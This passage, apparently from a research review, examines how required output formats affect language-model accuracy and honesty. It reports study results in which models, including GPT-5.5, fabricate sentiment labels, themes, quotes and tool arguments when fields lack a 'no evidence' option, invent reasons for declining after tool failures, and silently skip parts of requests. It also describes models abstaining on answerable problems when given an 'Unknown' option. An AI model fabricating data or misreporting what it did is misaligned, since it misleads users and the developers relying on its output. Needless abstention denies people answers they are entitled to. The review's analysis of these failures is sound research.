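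There is little evidence on newer models. *Prove What You Can* (2026) tested five fast or inexpensive ones, including DeepSeek V4 Flash, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on questions about what follows logically from a text. One method used a large schema with a free-text reasoning field before each step and verdict. The other asked for ordinary step-by-step reasoning in a two-field output. Accuracy with the large schema was within 0.1 points of the other method's on one dataset and 0.4 to 1.4 points higher on the rest. However, the two methods guide the reasoning differently, and neither produces plain prose. The result makes it less likely that size alone makes a schema harmful to these models, provided they can reason before each step and verdict.

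No published test appears to have repeated the full comparison of prose, requested format and enforced format on the leading models released in the second half of 2026. The finding that recent closed models lose little is therefore based on tests of small commercial models from an earlier generation and on Fan's tests, which covered a few larger models but not enforced formats.

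## Letting the model reason before it formats

If a model reasons worse because it has to write in a required format at the same time, letting it finish reasoning first should restore its accuracy. Developers can arrange this in several ways, which differ in whether the model knows about the format while it reasons and whether the mask applies to the reasoning.

The simplest method is to put a reasoning field before the answer field in the schema. This takes one call, but the format instruction and the mask apply to the whole output, including the reasoning.

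A model with hidden reasoning can also reason and format its answer in one call. The format instruction is already in the prompt while the model reasons, but the token mask applies only to the formatted output that follows.

Two-pass formatting omits the format from the first call and converts the prose answer to JSON in a second call. *CienaLLM* (2025) describes a system that extracts the impacts of climate events from news articles and can run either this way or with a single call. Draft-conditioned decoding is a version of two-pass formatting that always applies a mask in the second call.

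Trigger-based switching fits both stages into one call. The software lets the model write freely until a certain token appears, then applies the grammar from that point.

### Why an answer-only grammar limits what a model can compute

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves that some formats limit what a model can compute, regardless of its training. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of sequential steps per token. If a grammar permits only finitely many answers, such as "yes" and "no", it also limits how many tokens the model can write. The number of sequential steps then can't grow with the length of the question.

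One way to find out whether any route leads from one point to another on a map of one-way streets is to follow the streets one by one. This takes more steps on a larger map, where a route may pass through more intersections. A model that must answer yes or no immediately can't take extra steps, and it can solve only problems in TC0, a class that circuits of fixed depth can handle. The route problem is outside TC0 unless TC0 equals NL, a class that contains it, and complexity theorists widely believe that the two are different.

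Writing out intermediate steps removes this limit, because each token can record one more step. For any program that finishes in a polynomial number of steps, some model with a fixed number of layers could carry it out by writing down each step. Banerjee and colleagues show that a mask doesn't prevent this if the grammar allows the model to write out its steps before the answer.

The proof does not cover a schema with an unlimited free-text field, which permits infinitely many outputs, and the researchers leave that case open. But a schema with a reasoning field before the answer has the same structure as their extended grammar, so the theory gives no reason to expect a loss from it. The losses that Lee and colleagues measured with such schemas must have another cause. The second result also concerns only what some model could do, and a real model may still reason less well inside a JSON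 string than in prose.

A free-text field after the answer doesn't help, because the model writes its reasoning too late to affect the answer. A length limit on the reasoning field makes the set of outputs finite again. However, the proof is about questions of unlimited size, so a developer can't use it to determine whether 700 characters are enough for a particular problem. The limit in the proof also applies without masking, for example when a model obeys a request to reply only "yes" or "no", unless it can use hidden reasoning first.

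### Hidden reasoning and a second pass

Lee and colleagues tested two of the remedies on their six open-weight models, in 72 combinations of model, reasoning task and format. Two-pass formatting significantly improved accuracy in 42 combinations and worsened it in two, with an average gain of 6.8 points. Hidden reasoning improved it in 43 and worsened it in 11, with an average gain of 9.2 points.

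The next table compares one-pass and two-pass formatting without hidden reasoning. Each figure is the percentage-point difference from the same model's prose score, averaged over the four formats.

| Model | Science, one pass | Science, two passes | Math, one pass | Math, two passes | Logic puzzles, one pass | Logic puzzles, two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | −6 | +1 | −7 | +2 | −7 | +1 |
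| Qwen3 8B | −5 | +7 | −8 | −1 | −11 | +1 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −2 | +8 | −5 | +3 | +3 | +1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −5 | +4 | −7 | +1 | −4 | +2 |
| SmolLM3 3B | +3 | +4 | −10 | 0 | −6 | +1 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | −8 | −7 | −6 | +1 | +1 | +5 |

Two passes usually brought the score back to the prose level. In several cases the score rose well above it, which conversion alone shouldn't cause. The second call's prompt contained the task as well as the draft, so the model could correct the draft or solve the problem again. On the multiple-choice tasks, it could also supply a clear letter when the prose answer lacked one.

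A few failures don't show up in the averages. When the prompt described LaTeX with a grammar but no examples, Qwen3 8B scored 36 points lower on the logic puzzles than it did with prose, even with two passes. With one pass, it scored 31 points lower.

Reasoning for longer improves prose answers too, so the fair comparison is between formatted and prose answers that both use hidden reasoning. SmolLM3's prose score on the math problems, for example, rose from 67.4% to 89.0% with hidden reasoning. In that comparison, no model's formatted answers averaged more than three points below its prose answers on any of the three tasks. Hidden reasoning therefore removed most of the accuracy loss from formatting, as well as raising accuracy in general.

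The format instruction was in the prompt throughout, but it had little visible influence on the hidden reasoning, where at most 3% of sentences mentioned formatting. Reasoning length in the prose and formatted runs was strongly correlated across questions (r = 0.72), which suggests that length depended mainly on the question.

Most of the 11 cases that got worse probably came from the two OLMo models, and formats may have had little to do with the declines. OLMo 3 7B's score on the logic puzzles fell from 69.3% to 51.7% when it used hidden reasoning before an ordinary prose answer. The limit of 8,192 tokens per call may have caused this drop by cutting the model off before it answered.

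Neither hidden reasoning nor two-pass formatting fully restored the quality of open-ended writing. When Qwen3 8B wrote in LaTeX in a single pass, its quality score was 13.7 points lower than in prose. Hidden reasoning before that pass reduced the loss to 11.9 points, and two-pass formatting reduced it to 6.1. For Qwen3 32B, hidden reasoning increased the loss from 6.8 to 8.4 points, while two-pass formatting reduced it to 0.5. Two-pass formatting lets the model write the text before adding markup, whereas a model that only plans in advance still has to produce both at once.

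### Switching the mask on partway

CRANE, the method that Banerjee and colleagues built from their proof, switches the mask on and off as the model writes. The model is prompted to put formulas between the marks `<<` and `>>`. The software applies the grammar when the opening mark appears and lifts it after the closing mark. This can happen several times in one answer, because the model may write intermediate formulas before the final one.

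The researchers tested it on GSM-Symbolic, which replaces the names and numbers in school math problems with variables, so that the answer is a formula. A program then checked whether each formula was equivalent to the correct one. These are the results for four of the nine models, in percent:

| Model | Answer only, no mask | Answer only, masked | Free reasoning, no mask | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
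| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 21 | 22 | 26 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 27 | 29 | 29 | 38 |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled to Llama 8B | 12 | 13 | 21 | 31 |
| QwQ 32B | 37 | 38 | 43 | 46 |

CRANE's largest gain over free reasoning was ten points. Some of its advantage came from producing fewer malformed formulas. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, the share of valid formulas rose from 90% to 100%. Across the nine models, masking an answer-only reply changed the score by −1 to +5 points. The answer-only replies therefore did worse because they left out the reasoning steps, which fits the proof, rather than because of the mask.

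On FOLIO, where models translate English statements into formal logic, CRANE beat ordinary masking by three to seven points. The grammar for this task already allowed reasoning in comments, so the model could do some reasoning even under ordinary masking.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) propose a simpler switch, In-Writing, in *Thinking Before Constraining*. The model answers an ordinary prose prompt. When it produces the special token that would end its answer, the software applies the mask and makes the model add a short JSON object with the final answer. The mask does not constrain the reasoning, and the prompt need not mention JSON.

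The choice of trigger matters a great deal. In another version, an opening brace also switched the mask on, since JSON objects start with one. This version often cut the model off in the middle of its working, probably because braces are also common in mathematical notation. The table gives percent accuracy on GSM8K, averaged over nine prompts without solved examples. In the two-pass runs, Qwen3 32B extracted the answers for every model except Llama. The Llama score comes from Tam and colleagues, who used Claude 3 Haiku.

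| Model | Prose | JSON throughout | Two-pass | Trigger: brace or end | Trigger: end only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 66.2 | 48.9 | 74.7 | 77.9 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 34.8 | 66.9 | 73.7 | 59.0 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 91.7 | 89.2 | 89.8 | 79.1 | 91.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 89.9 | 85.7 | 92.1 | 61.9 | 93.4 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 72.8 | 46.7 | 81.8 | 69.0 | 83.0 |

The early trigger lowered Qwen3.5 9B's score by more than 31 points. It did not lower Llama 3 8B's score, so a developer who tested only Llama would have missed the problem.

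The prose, two-pass and end-trigger columns use the same reasoning, so they differ only in how software or a model extracted the answer. Qwen3 1.7B scored 34.8% in prose largely because it wrote the expected phrase, such as "answer is", less than half the time. The end trigger makes the answer readable without changing the reasoning.

The largest gain over two-pass formatting, 27 points for Gemma 2 9B on medical diagnosis, also came mostly from producing answers the scorer could read. Nguyen and colleagues found that the converting model sometimes put a conversational phrase before a correct diagnosis, and the scorer then failed to recognize the answer.

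They also report gains of up to 32 points over CRANE on GSM-Symbolic, but they checked the formulas by hand and treated different kinds of division and rounding as equivalent, while the CRANE scores came from a stricter automatic check. Their objection to CRANE's design is more convincing. CRANE masks intermediate formulas too, so a grammar without a rounding function can stop a model from rounding while it is still working out the answer.

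Deng, Kung and Peng (2025), in *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation*, avoid switching altogether. The language model's prompt contains only the task. A separate small model estimates how likely each possible next token is to lead to a finished text that fits the required template, and the software favors tokens with higher estimates. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B scored 85.2% this way, compared with 82.3% when the prompt included instructions to use the template and 81.3% when a mask enforced it. The template was a sentence beginning "The final answer is", so the result is weak evidence about JSON.

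### Drafting first and masking second

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, start from the scaling factor $Z_t$, the total probability the model gives to the tokens the grammar allows. They measure how far masking moves a model from its usual behavior by averaging this sum over the outputs it produces under the mask:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{1}{Z_t}$$

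In the spider example, $Z_t$ was 0.30 at the opening brace and 0.55 at the number, so $-\ln Z_t$ summed to about 1.8. Suppose the model first writes in prose that a spider has eight legs, and then sees that draft along with the request for JSON. An opening brace and the number 8 are now much more likely. If the two values of $Z_t$ rise to 0.90 and 0.95, the sum falls to about 0.16, because the mask removes less probability even though the grammar is the same.

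The procedure has two steps. The model answers the question in prose, and then the same model or a smaller one writes the JSON under a mask with the draft in its context. Reddy and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. On MATH-500, the schema had a list of steps before the answer, so ordinary masking also left room for reasoning. Accuracy is in percent:

| Model | Prose draft | Ordinary masking | Draft, then masking |
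|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.6 | 6.0 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6 | 15.0 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 54.2 | 33.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.4 | 43.6 | 52.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2 | 28.6 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.0 | 47.6 | 58.6 |

The draft helped every model, but the paper's explanation for the gain is less certain. Across individual drafts, the probability of the allowed tokens correlated with correct answers (r = 0.71). But the two Llama models had the largest increases in that probability and the smallest accuracy gains in the same test, at six points each. In the paper's opening example, the model has to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and give only the answer. Under the mask it wrote 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, and after a draft it wrote the correct 14. The lack of written working explains that mistake at least as well as the mask does.

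Some of the gain also came from generating more tokens. When both methods had the same total number of tokens, drafting first still scored higher, but it gained Qwen2.5 1.5B only 3.4 points with a budget of 600 tokens. When the draft was limited to 256 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, hardly better than with ordinary masking.

In one experiment, hidden reasoning did not fully protect a model from the effects of a required format. The model, a 1.5-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek R1 that reasons before it answers, solved 63.2% of the problems without a required format. It solved 51.2% when a mask constrained only the answer after the reasoning, and 62.6% when a different model of the same size converted its draft to the format. Reddy and colleagues attribute the drop to the mask, but the model may also have been poor at writing JSON. The experiment can't separate these explanations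 because a different model did the conversion.

### What each method costs

| Method | Calls | Prompt mentions the format during reasoning | Mask covers the reasoning | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning field first | 1 | Yes | Yes | Reasoning inside the field |
| Hidden reasoning | 1 | Yes | No | The hidden reasoning itself |
| CRANE | 1 | Yes | Only inside the marks | 1 to 24 tokens more than free reasoning |
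| Trigger at the end | 1 | Not necessarily | No | 5 to 20 tokens |
| Two-pass formatting | 2 | No | No | Roughly double the tokens |
| Draft, then masking | 2 | No | No | 13% to 46% more time than masking alone |

The extra computation a second pass needs depends on how much it has to write. Lee and colleagues had it reproduce both the reasoning and the answer, which roughly doubled the number of tokens. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the second model returned only the answer, which added two to five output tokens, though it still had to read the whole draft.

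By these figures, a trigger at the end adds the least overhead, but it requires control over the decoding software. CRANE needs the model's token scores, which many commercial services don't provide. Developers who use closed models will therefore usually have to choose between two-pass formatting, which works with any model, hidden reasoning, and a reasoning field.

### What conversion can change

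Converting a draft answer to JSON can make a correct answer wrong. Reddy and colleagues found that when the draft was right, the JSON was also right 72.9% to 83.6% of the time across four models. Qwen2.5 7B lost about a quarter of its correct answers at this step, although all of its output in a related test was valid JSON. When the draft was wrong, the JSON was right at most 3.3% of the time.

Some of these losses may be correct answers in a notation that the scoring didn't recognize. Lee and colleagues found this scoring error on the same set of problems. When they used a language model as the judge, two-pass answers to the math problems were about as accurate as prose. Not every conversion therefore causes a loss of a quarter, but a loss that large is a good reason to check the converted answer against the original before relying on it.

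Converting a prose answer to JSON can change it. In one GSM8K response that Nguyen and colleagues published, the prose ended with $52,500 but the JSON field contained 52. The model may have stopped there because the field did not allow a comma. In another, the prose gave a final answer of 0 but the field contained 30. Both prose answers were already wrong, but the program would have received a different wrong answer from the one the model had reached.

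Conversion can also correct an answer. On Last Letter, converting models sometimes turned a wrong answer into a right one by removing stray hyphens or spaces. This is useful to a developer, but the structured answer then no longer faithfully records what the first pass produced.

Errors of meaning are harder to notice. *Models Can Model, But Can't Bind* (2026) had GPT-5 nano copy the data from 100 written planning problems into JSON, so that a second stage could write code to solve them. In some failures, the model recorded a 90% confidence level as 90 when the code needed 0.9, or entered null where the correct value was zero. Null suggests missing information, but zero in that dataset meant that a machine does not process a job.

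No published study appears to have measured how often converting an answer into a schema drops hedges, caveats or refusals. Most of the experiments above checked only whether the final answer was right, and in the writing tests a language model graded the quality of the prose. But if the model writes "probably March 14, but the notes are unclear" in the first pass, a date field can keep only the date. If the model declines to answer in the first pass, a mask on the second call can still force it to enter a value.

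The closest evidence comes from models that rewrite prose as prose. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) examined model-written summaries of Japanese YouTube videos about health. The summaries tended to contain fewer conversational expressions of doubt than the transcripts. Formal expressions of doubt increased in some conditions, but by less. Summaries have to leave things out, so they may lose more of these expressions than a conversion that tries to keep everything that fits the schema.

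*Possible or Definite?* (2026) tests whether a model rewriting clinical text preserves the certainty of a diagnosis or turns a possible diagnosis into a definite one. It also compares an ordinary prompt with one that tells the model to preserve hedges. Researchers could run the same test on two-pass formatting by converting hedged prose answers into a schema with and without a field for caveats.

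## What models do when the format has no place for "no evidence"

Most of the experiments so far used questions with a right answer. Software also prompts models for information that the input does not contain. For example, a support ticket form may require the customer's mood even when nobody has transcribed the call. A model answering in prose can reply that the mood is unknown, but a required field with a fixed list of moods forces it to choose one.

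Usman (2026, *PhantomFill*) asked thirteen models questions about information missing from their inputs, and changed only the format of the answer. Usman concludes that the form itself causes models to fabricate. The results show this clearly for only one model, GPT-5.5. Most of the others fabricated almost as often in prose as in the form, and one stopped fabricating when the form left no honest option.

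### The same question in three formats

The main test uses 40 synthetic social media posts on subjects such as health, finance and parenting. Each post comes with engagement counts, for example 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of any reply. The model has to describe how people are reacting, and Usman counts any specific claim about the replies as a fabrication.

In the prose condition, the model answers in two to four sentences. In the second condition, it fills in a JSON object in which every field accepts "insufficient evidence" or null. In the third, the JSON fields are required and have no such option. They include a sentiment label from a fixed list, a list of themes with a minimum number of entries, and a representative reaction. In the main test, the prompt requested these formats but nothing enforced them, so a model could still break the format and refuse in prose.

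A second test uses 20 support tickets. Each lists details such as the call's length, its priority and the number of earlier contacts, but has a note in place of the missing transcript. The schema has fields for the customer's sentiment, the main complaints and a verbatim quote.

Both tests have control versions that include the missing evidence, either three consistent replies or the transcript of the call. These controls would expose a model that seems honest only because it claims to lack evidence whenever it can.

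A program scored the JSON answers by checking for concrete values. Prose is harder to score, so Usman used another model as the judge. A second judge agreed with it 93% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.61, so the prose figures are less certain than the JSON ones. The table gives the percentage of answers about the posts that contained a fabrication, with 40 trials per figure (53 for Opus in JSON).

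| Model | Prose | JSON with escape values | JSON with required fields | Change from prose to required fields (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98 | 100 | 100 | +2 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65 | 92 | 100 | +35 |
| Mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 100 | +18 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 | +5 |
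| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 | +8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 | +12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 | −55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 | −8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 | +13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 | +98 |

### One clear reversal

GPT-5.5 fabricated once in 40 prose answers, never when it had an escape value, and every time when the fields were required. This difference is too large to be explained by chance. In one case, it reported that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had not seen. On the tickets, it never fabricated in prose or with an escape value, but did so 20 out of 20 times with required fields. GPT-5.5 was the only model that never fabricated and never broke the format when it had an escape value.

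The nine open-weight models already fabricated in 91% of their prose answers on average, so required fields could raise that average only slightly. Gemma 4 e4B's fabrication rate rose by 35 points and Mistral 7B's by 18, which suggests that a format can make some of these models fabricate more. The rates for the other seven rose by 12 points or less.

The Claude models differed from GPT-5.5 and from one another. Haiku 4.5 fabricated in 55% of its prose answers, but it refused to complete the required fields in all 40 trials and explained why it couldn't do so honestly. Sonnet 4.6 fabricated nearly every time in every format. Opus 4.8 never fabricated in prose, and with required fields it refused in 39 of 53 trials and fabricated in seven.

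Usman argues that resistance to fabrication comes from training rather than size, because Sonnet did worse than the other two models, including Haiku, the smallest. That is plausible, but testing three models from one company isn't enough to separate the effects of training and size.

The wording of the question may have hidden a larger effect of format in the open-weight models. The prose fabrication rate was 39% in an earlier version of the task, compared with an average of 75% across all the models in the table. The two figures may not cover the same models, but the gap suggests that the later wording encourages guessing. A more neutral question would leave more room for the format to make a difference.

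Usman ran GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI and the Claude models in Claude Code, which also complicates the results because both programming tools may add their own instructions to the prompt. Usman argues that hidden instructions would only make the measured effect smaller, but they could just as well include directions to finish every task and follow formats exactly, which would make fabrication more likely when the fields are required. GPT-5.5 used the same tool for all three formats, so the tool alone can't explain the reversal, but it may have strengthened it. The different tools may also explain some of the contrast between GPT-5.5 and the Claude models.

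### Escape values under enforcement

Usman also tested five of the open-weight models with a mask, which made it impossible to refuse in prose. The models fabricated in 98% to 100% of trials when the schema had no escape value, and in 100% when it had one. In about 200 trials with an escape value, no model used it for the sentiment, the themes or the representative reaction.

The models did enter "insufficient evidence" 12 times for a fourth field, the level of controversy. In a typical case, the model called the sentiment "positive", listed three themes, quoted a reaction nobody had written, and then entered "insufficient evidence" for controversy. Usman interprets this as a sign that the models noticed the option but avoided it where it would have replaced an answer. The evidence for that is thin. Nine of the 12 cases came from Qwen2.5 7B and three from Llama 3.1 8B, while the other three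 models never used the escape value. The models may also have found controversy harder to guess, because a high number of likes suggests approval but is weak evidence about disagreement.

Masking preserves the relative probabilities of the permitted tokens, so it isn't surprising that permitting an escape value had so little effect. Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.30 and the first token of "insufficient evidence" 0.001. If the mask removes every other token, the model will still choose "positive" 300 times as often.

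Adding an escape value to the schema was not enough to stop these five models from fabricating. The experiment can't show whether masking increases fabrication, because the same models had already fabricated in 98% to 100% of trials without masking, when only prompted for JSON with an escape value. Usman also did not run GPT-5.5 under a mask.

Among the open-weight models in the main test, only Gemma 4 26B clearly benefited from an escape value. Its fabrication rate was 60% with the escape value and 88% in prose. Usman's summary that all nine open-weight models ignored the option is therefore too strong.

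### An instruction not to guess

A developer might try to solve the problem in the prompt. Usman added an instruction that forbade the model from inferring sentiment and told it to say when there was no reaction data. In the earlier version of the task, this cut fabrication in prose from 39% to 4%.

With required fields, the instruction made no difference to GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B or the two Gemma models. Opus resisted fabricating with or without it. Phi-4 fabricated every time without the instruction and never with it. Usman ran only ten trials per model, so a model that fabricated in all ten could have a true rate as low as about 72%, but even that rate rules out an improvement like the one in prose.

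Phi-4 avoided fabrication by entering null in every field, although the schema did not allow nulls. A mask would have blocked them and forced the model to enter something else. A developer who enforces the schema to prevent invalid output can therefore also remove the only honest answers.

### A label for every customer, but no invented quotes

GPT-5.5's answers about the support tickets differed sharply by field:

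| Required field | Type | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's sentiment | Closed choice | 20 of 20 |
| Main complaints | List | 3 of 20 |
| Representative quote | Free text | 0 of 20 |

In the quote field, GPT-5.5 wrote disclaimers such as "no quote available". The sentiment field couldn't hold a disclaimer, so the model chose a label such as "frustrated". Usman concludes that fields like this are the most dangerous, and recommends an escape value in every required closed-choice field. Usman puts lists with a minimum number of entries in the same category, but GPT-5.5 seldom invented complaints to fill one, and a list of free-text entries can also hold a disclaimer.

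The 100% fabrication rate on the tickets comes entirely from the sentiment label, which may not really be a fabrication. A high-priority ticket from a customer who has already made contact three times gives some evidence of frustration. A model could reasonably treat a required sentiment field as a request for its best guess, as might a person filling in the same form.

The objection is weaker for the social media posts, where GPT-5.5 also listed themes from unseen replies. Like counts may hint at approval, but they don't show what people wrote. GPT-5.5 also used the escape value whenever it had one, although it could still have guessed. But GPT-5.5 may take "insufficient evidence" in the list as a sign that the developer does not want guesses. A clearer test would omit the escape value and compare a field named "estimated sentiment" with one named "sentiment stated by the customer".

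None of the Claude models fabricated anything about the tickets in any format. In all 20 trials, Sonnet refused to fill in the required fields, although it had invented a crowd's reaction in 90% of the trials with posts. Opus returned a JSON object of its own design, with a status of "insufficient data" and a reason. When the transcript was present, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every field correctly, so the missing evidence caused the refusals.

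Usman suggests that safety training may make a model more careful about attributing made-up words to one person than about describing a crowd. Usman also points out that the ticket schema requires a verbatim quote, which makes the missing evidence much harder to overlook. Either way, a low fabrication rate on one schema is weak evidence that the same model will be honest on another.

### A missing slot or trained compliance

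GPT-5.5 may have fabricated because the form had no place for "no evidence", or because its training had taught it to complete a requested format even when it should decline. The missing option is certainly part of the explanation, since the fabrications disappeared when Usman added an escape value. But it can't be the whole explanation, because nothing enforced the format. Haiku refused in prose, and GPT-5.5 could have done the same but never did.

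OpenAI has trained models to match complicated schemas since 2024, and its tests independently support the compliance explanation. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test in which researchers removed the images from questions about charts and measured how often the model answered anyway. Some of the prompts had strict output requirements, such as "Only output an integer".

| Model | Answered anyway, strict output | Answered anyway, lenient output |
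|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 88.8% | 54.0% |

OpenAI concludes that GPT-5.2 put following instructions ahead of abstaining. GPT-5.1 answered no more often under the same strict requirements than under lenient ones, so the lack of a place for "no evidence" can't explain the difference between the two models. GPT-5.2 handled the conflict differently, most likely because of its training. The strict and lenient prompts may have differed in other ways, which makes the comparison less controlled than Usman's. GPT-5.2 also answered more often than GPT-5.1 under lenient requirements, so strict formats account for only part of the increase.

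OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports deception on prompts that resemble ordinary use, so it doesn't show whether the newer model handles this conflict better. It does note that GPT-5.4 is worse than GPT-5.2 at asking for context in health conversations when information may be missing.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of adding a place to report failure. Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked to look up values such as an account balance with a tool that always failed, returning an error, an empty result or unreadable text such as "#Zx!!". The researchers counted a reply as dishonest if it gave a value without a warning, or if it made up a reason for declining, such as a policy against sharing balances.

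The model was never dishonest under their standard prompt when the tool reported an error. When the tool reported success but replaced the value with "[REDACTED]", 45.3% of replies were dishonest. The overall rate was 14.1%, and the researchers tried three changes to the prompt to reduce it:

| Change to the standard prompt | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|
| None | 14.1% |
| Added an instruction to verify the tool's result | 6.5% |
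| Replaced the instruction to rely on the tool with one to verify its result | 4.5% |
| Required a line reading "OK" or "FAILED" before the answer | 0.9% |

Sethi and colleagues think the status line works because it names a state the model can report instead of answering. Adding the line to the standard prompts of three frameworks for building agents also reduced dishonesty. With CrewAI's prompt, the dishonesty rate fell from 28.3% to 6.1% on the half of the subject areas they had set aside for the final test.

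These results don't isolate the effect of a slot. The model answered in prose throughout, so it always had room to report the failure. The instruction for the status line also listed what counts as a failure, including nulls, redacted values and unreadable text. That list may explain much of the effect, since the model was already honest when the tool labeled the failure. Every lookup failed, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have scored perfectly, and the test can't show whether the status line would make a model reject good results.

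The evidence fits a combination of the two explanations. When a format has no place for "no evidence", a model that lacks evidence can't both follow the format and be honest, and training largely determines which it does. An escape value removes this conflict, but it helps only if the model can tell that evidence is missing and has learned to respond to that. The small open-weight models in Usman's study usually fabricated in prose too, so they lacked at least one of these abilities even without a forced format.

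### Invented arguments in tool calls

A tool call is also a form, with the tool's arguments (its inputs) as the fields. An invented argument can do more harm than an invented label because the software may act on it immediately.

Researchers have described this problem for years. *HammerBench* (2024), a test of phone assistants, describes a user who wants to check an airline points balance. The assistant asks for a name and an ID number, and the user gives only the name, Bob. The model then calls the tool with the ID "123456789". *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a case where a user asks to add a company's stock to a watchlist without naming the company. The original model adds Apple, while a version trained to take its uncertainty into account asks which company the user means.

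Some models ask for missing details without that training. In *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (2026), a user tells a car assistant to fill up the tank, and Qwen3 8B asks how many liters. But when the researchers removed the refueling tool, the same model skipped that part of the request without mentioning it and started the engine. Another model, xLAM-2 8B, called a stock-ordering tool that was no longer on its list, with every argument correct. Asking for a missing detail and reporting a missing tool therefore seem to be separate skills.

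These cases show that models invent arguments, but not how often. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports some rates for twelve models that used real commercial data services. One service's schema had 20 parameters, though the task needed only three. The others included a pagination cursor, a code the service issues for fetching the next page of results, which a model can't know in advance. Two models filled in a parameter of this kind in every call (58 out of 58 and 67 out of 67), while five others never did. One model entered an asterisk in every field, apparently as a wildcard, although no such symbol appears in the schema.

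A missing slot can't explain this behavior, because the models could leave these parameters out, and several did. Some models always filled them in and others never did, which suggests differences in training, as did the contrast between the two GPT-5 versions. Li and colleagues got rid of the invented arguments by showing the models only the three parameters they needed.

Closed lists led to a different kind of error. One car-listing service described its condition parameter as "used or new". When the researchers asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models entered "used" in all 23 calls. The service returned 21 plausible listings, but not what the user had asked for. The service does accept a value for certified cars, and the error disappeared when the researchers put the full list of values in the schema. The models had chosen the closest option they could see rather than inventing anything,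 and nothing in the tool call recorded the compromise. An "other" value would help here in the same way that "insufficient evidence" helps when information is missing.

### Placeholders that look like data

Some developers tell a model exactly what to enter when a required value is missing. *SO-Bench* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models extract information from images, and its prompt covers required fields that the model can't read. Unless the schema specifies a default, the model should enter `#` for text, 0 for a number, false for a yes-or-no field, January 1, 1970 for a date, and the first value on the list for a closed-choice field.

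The prompt also forbids hallucination, and a model that follows these rules isn't guessing. But the program that receives the answer often can't distinguish a placeholder from a real value. A `#` is easy to recognize, but a 0 could be a real price or count. If a list of moods begins with "angry", every customer whose mood is unknown is recorded as angry. Feng and colleagues applied the same rules when they created the reference answers, so their benchmark can mark such an entry as correct.

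Two other benchmarks, both named *ExtractBench*, penalize models for filling in values that the document doesn't contain. The February *ExtractBench* (2026) counts such a value as a hallucination, and a value the model failed to extract as an omission. It separates them because a hallucination can put false information into a database, while an omission only loses true information. The July *ExtractBench* (2026) gives a model credit for leaving a blank field null and lowers its score for filling it in. Both would count "angry" as an error if the mood were unknown, although the same entry could earn full marks under the placeholder rules.

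## Whether a field for uncertainty or open problems gets honest use

Most of the open-weight models in Usman's tests filled in values they had no evidence for, even when an escape value was available. A model with the option to decline may also decline questions it could have answered.

### "Unknown" as a third answer

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, tested for this opposite failure with 1,000 logic problems. Half came from FLD, a set of machine-generated puzzles that take up to 20 steps, and half from FOLIO, which people wrote in everyday language. Each problem lists some facts and a conclusion, and the model decides whether the conclusion is true or false. Three models answered every problem twice, first with only those two options and then with "Unknown" (or "Uncertain", for FOLIO) as a third.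 None of the problems called for the third option. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Problems | Accuracy, two options | Accuracy, three options | Chose "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FLD | 78.4 | 53.0 | 42.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FOLIO | 87.0 | 75.4 | 19.4 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | FLD | 61.9 | 23.2 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | FOLIO | 84.2 | 72.0 | 22.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | FLD | 76.5 | 54.1 | 38.6 |
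| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | FOLIO | 88.0 | 79.2 | 15.4 |

On average, accuracy fell by 19.8 points and the models abstained on 34.5% of the problems. Ling and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of an extra option can trigger abstention. When they replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the abstention rate changed by at most 6.2 points. One model explained that it would choose "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty".

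This result is less surprising because the prompt still included the question of whether the conclusion was "true, false, or undetermined" before the options True, False and Cerulean, so a model could work out that Cerulean meant "undetermined". The test shows that models infer an option's role from the instructions. Testing whether they would choose any extra option would require a prompt with no reference to a third possibility.

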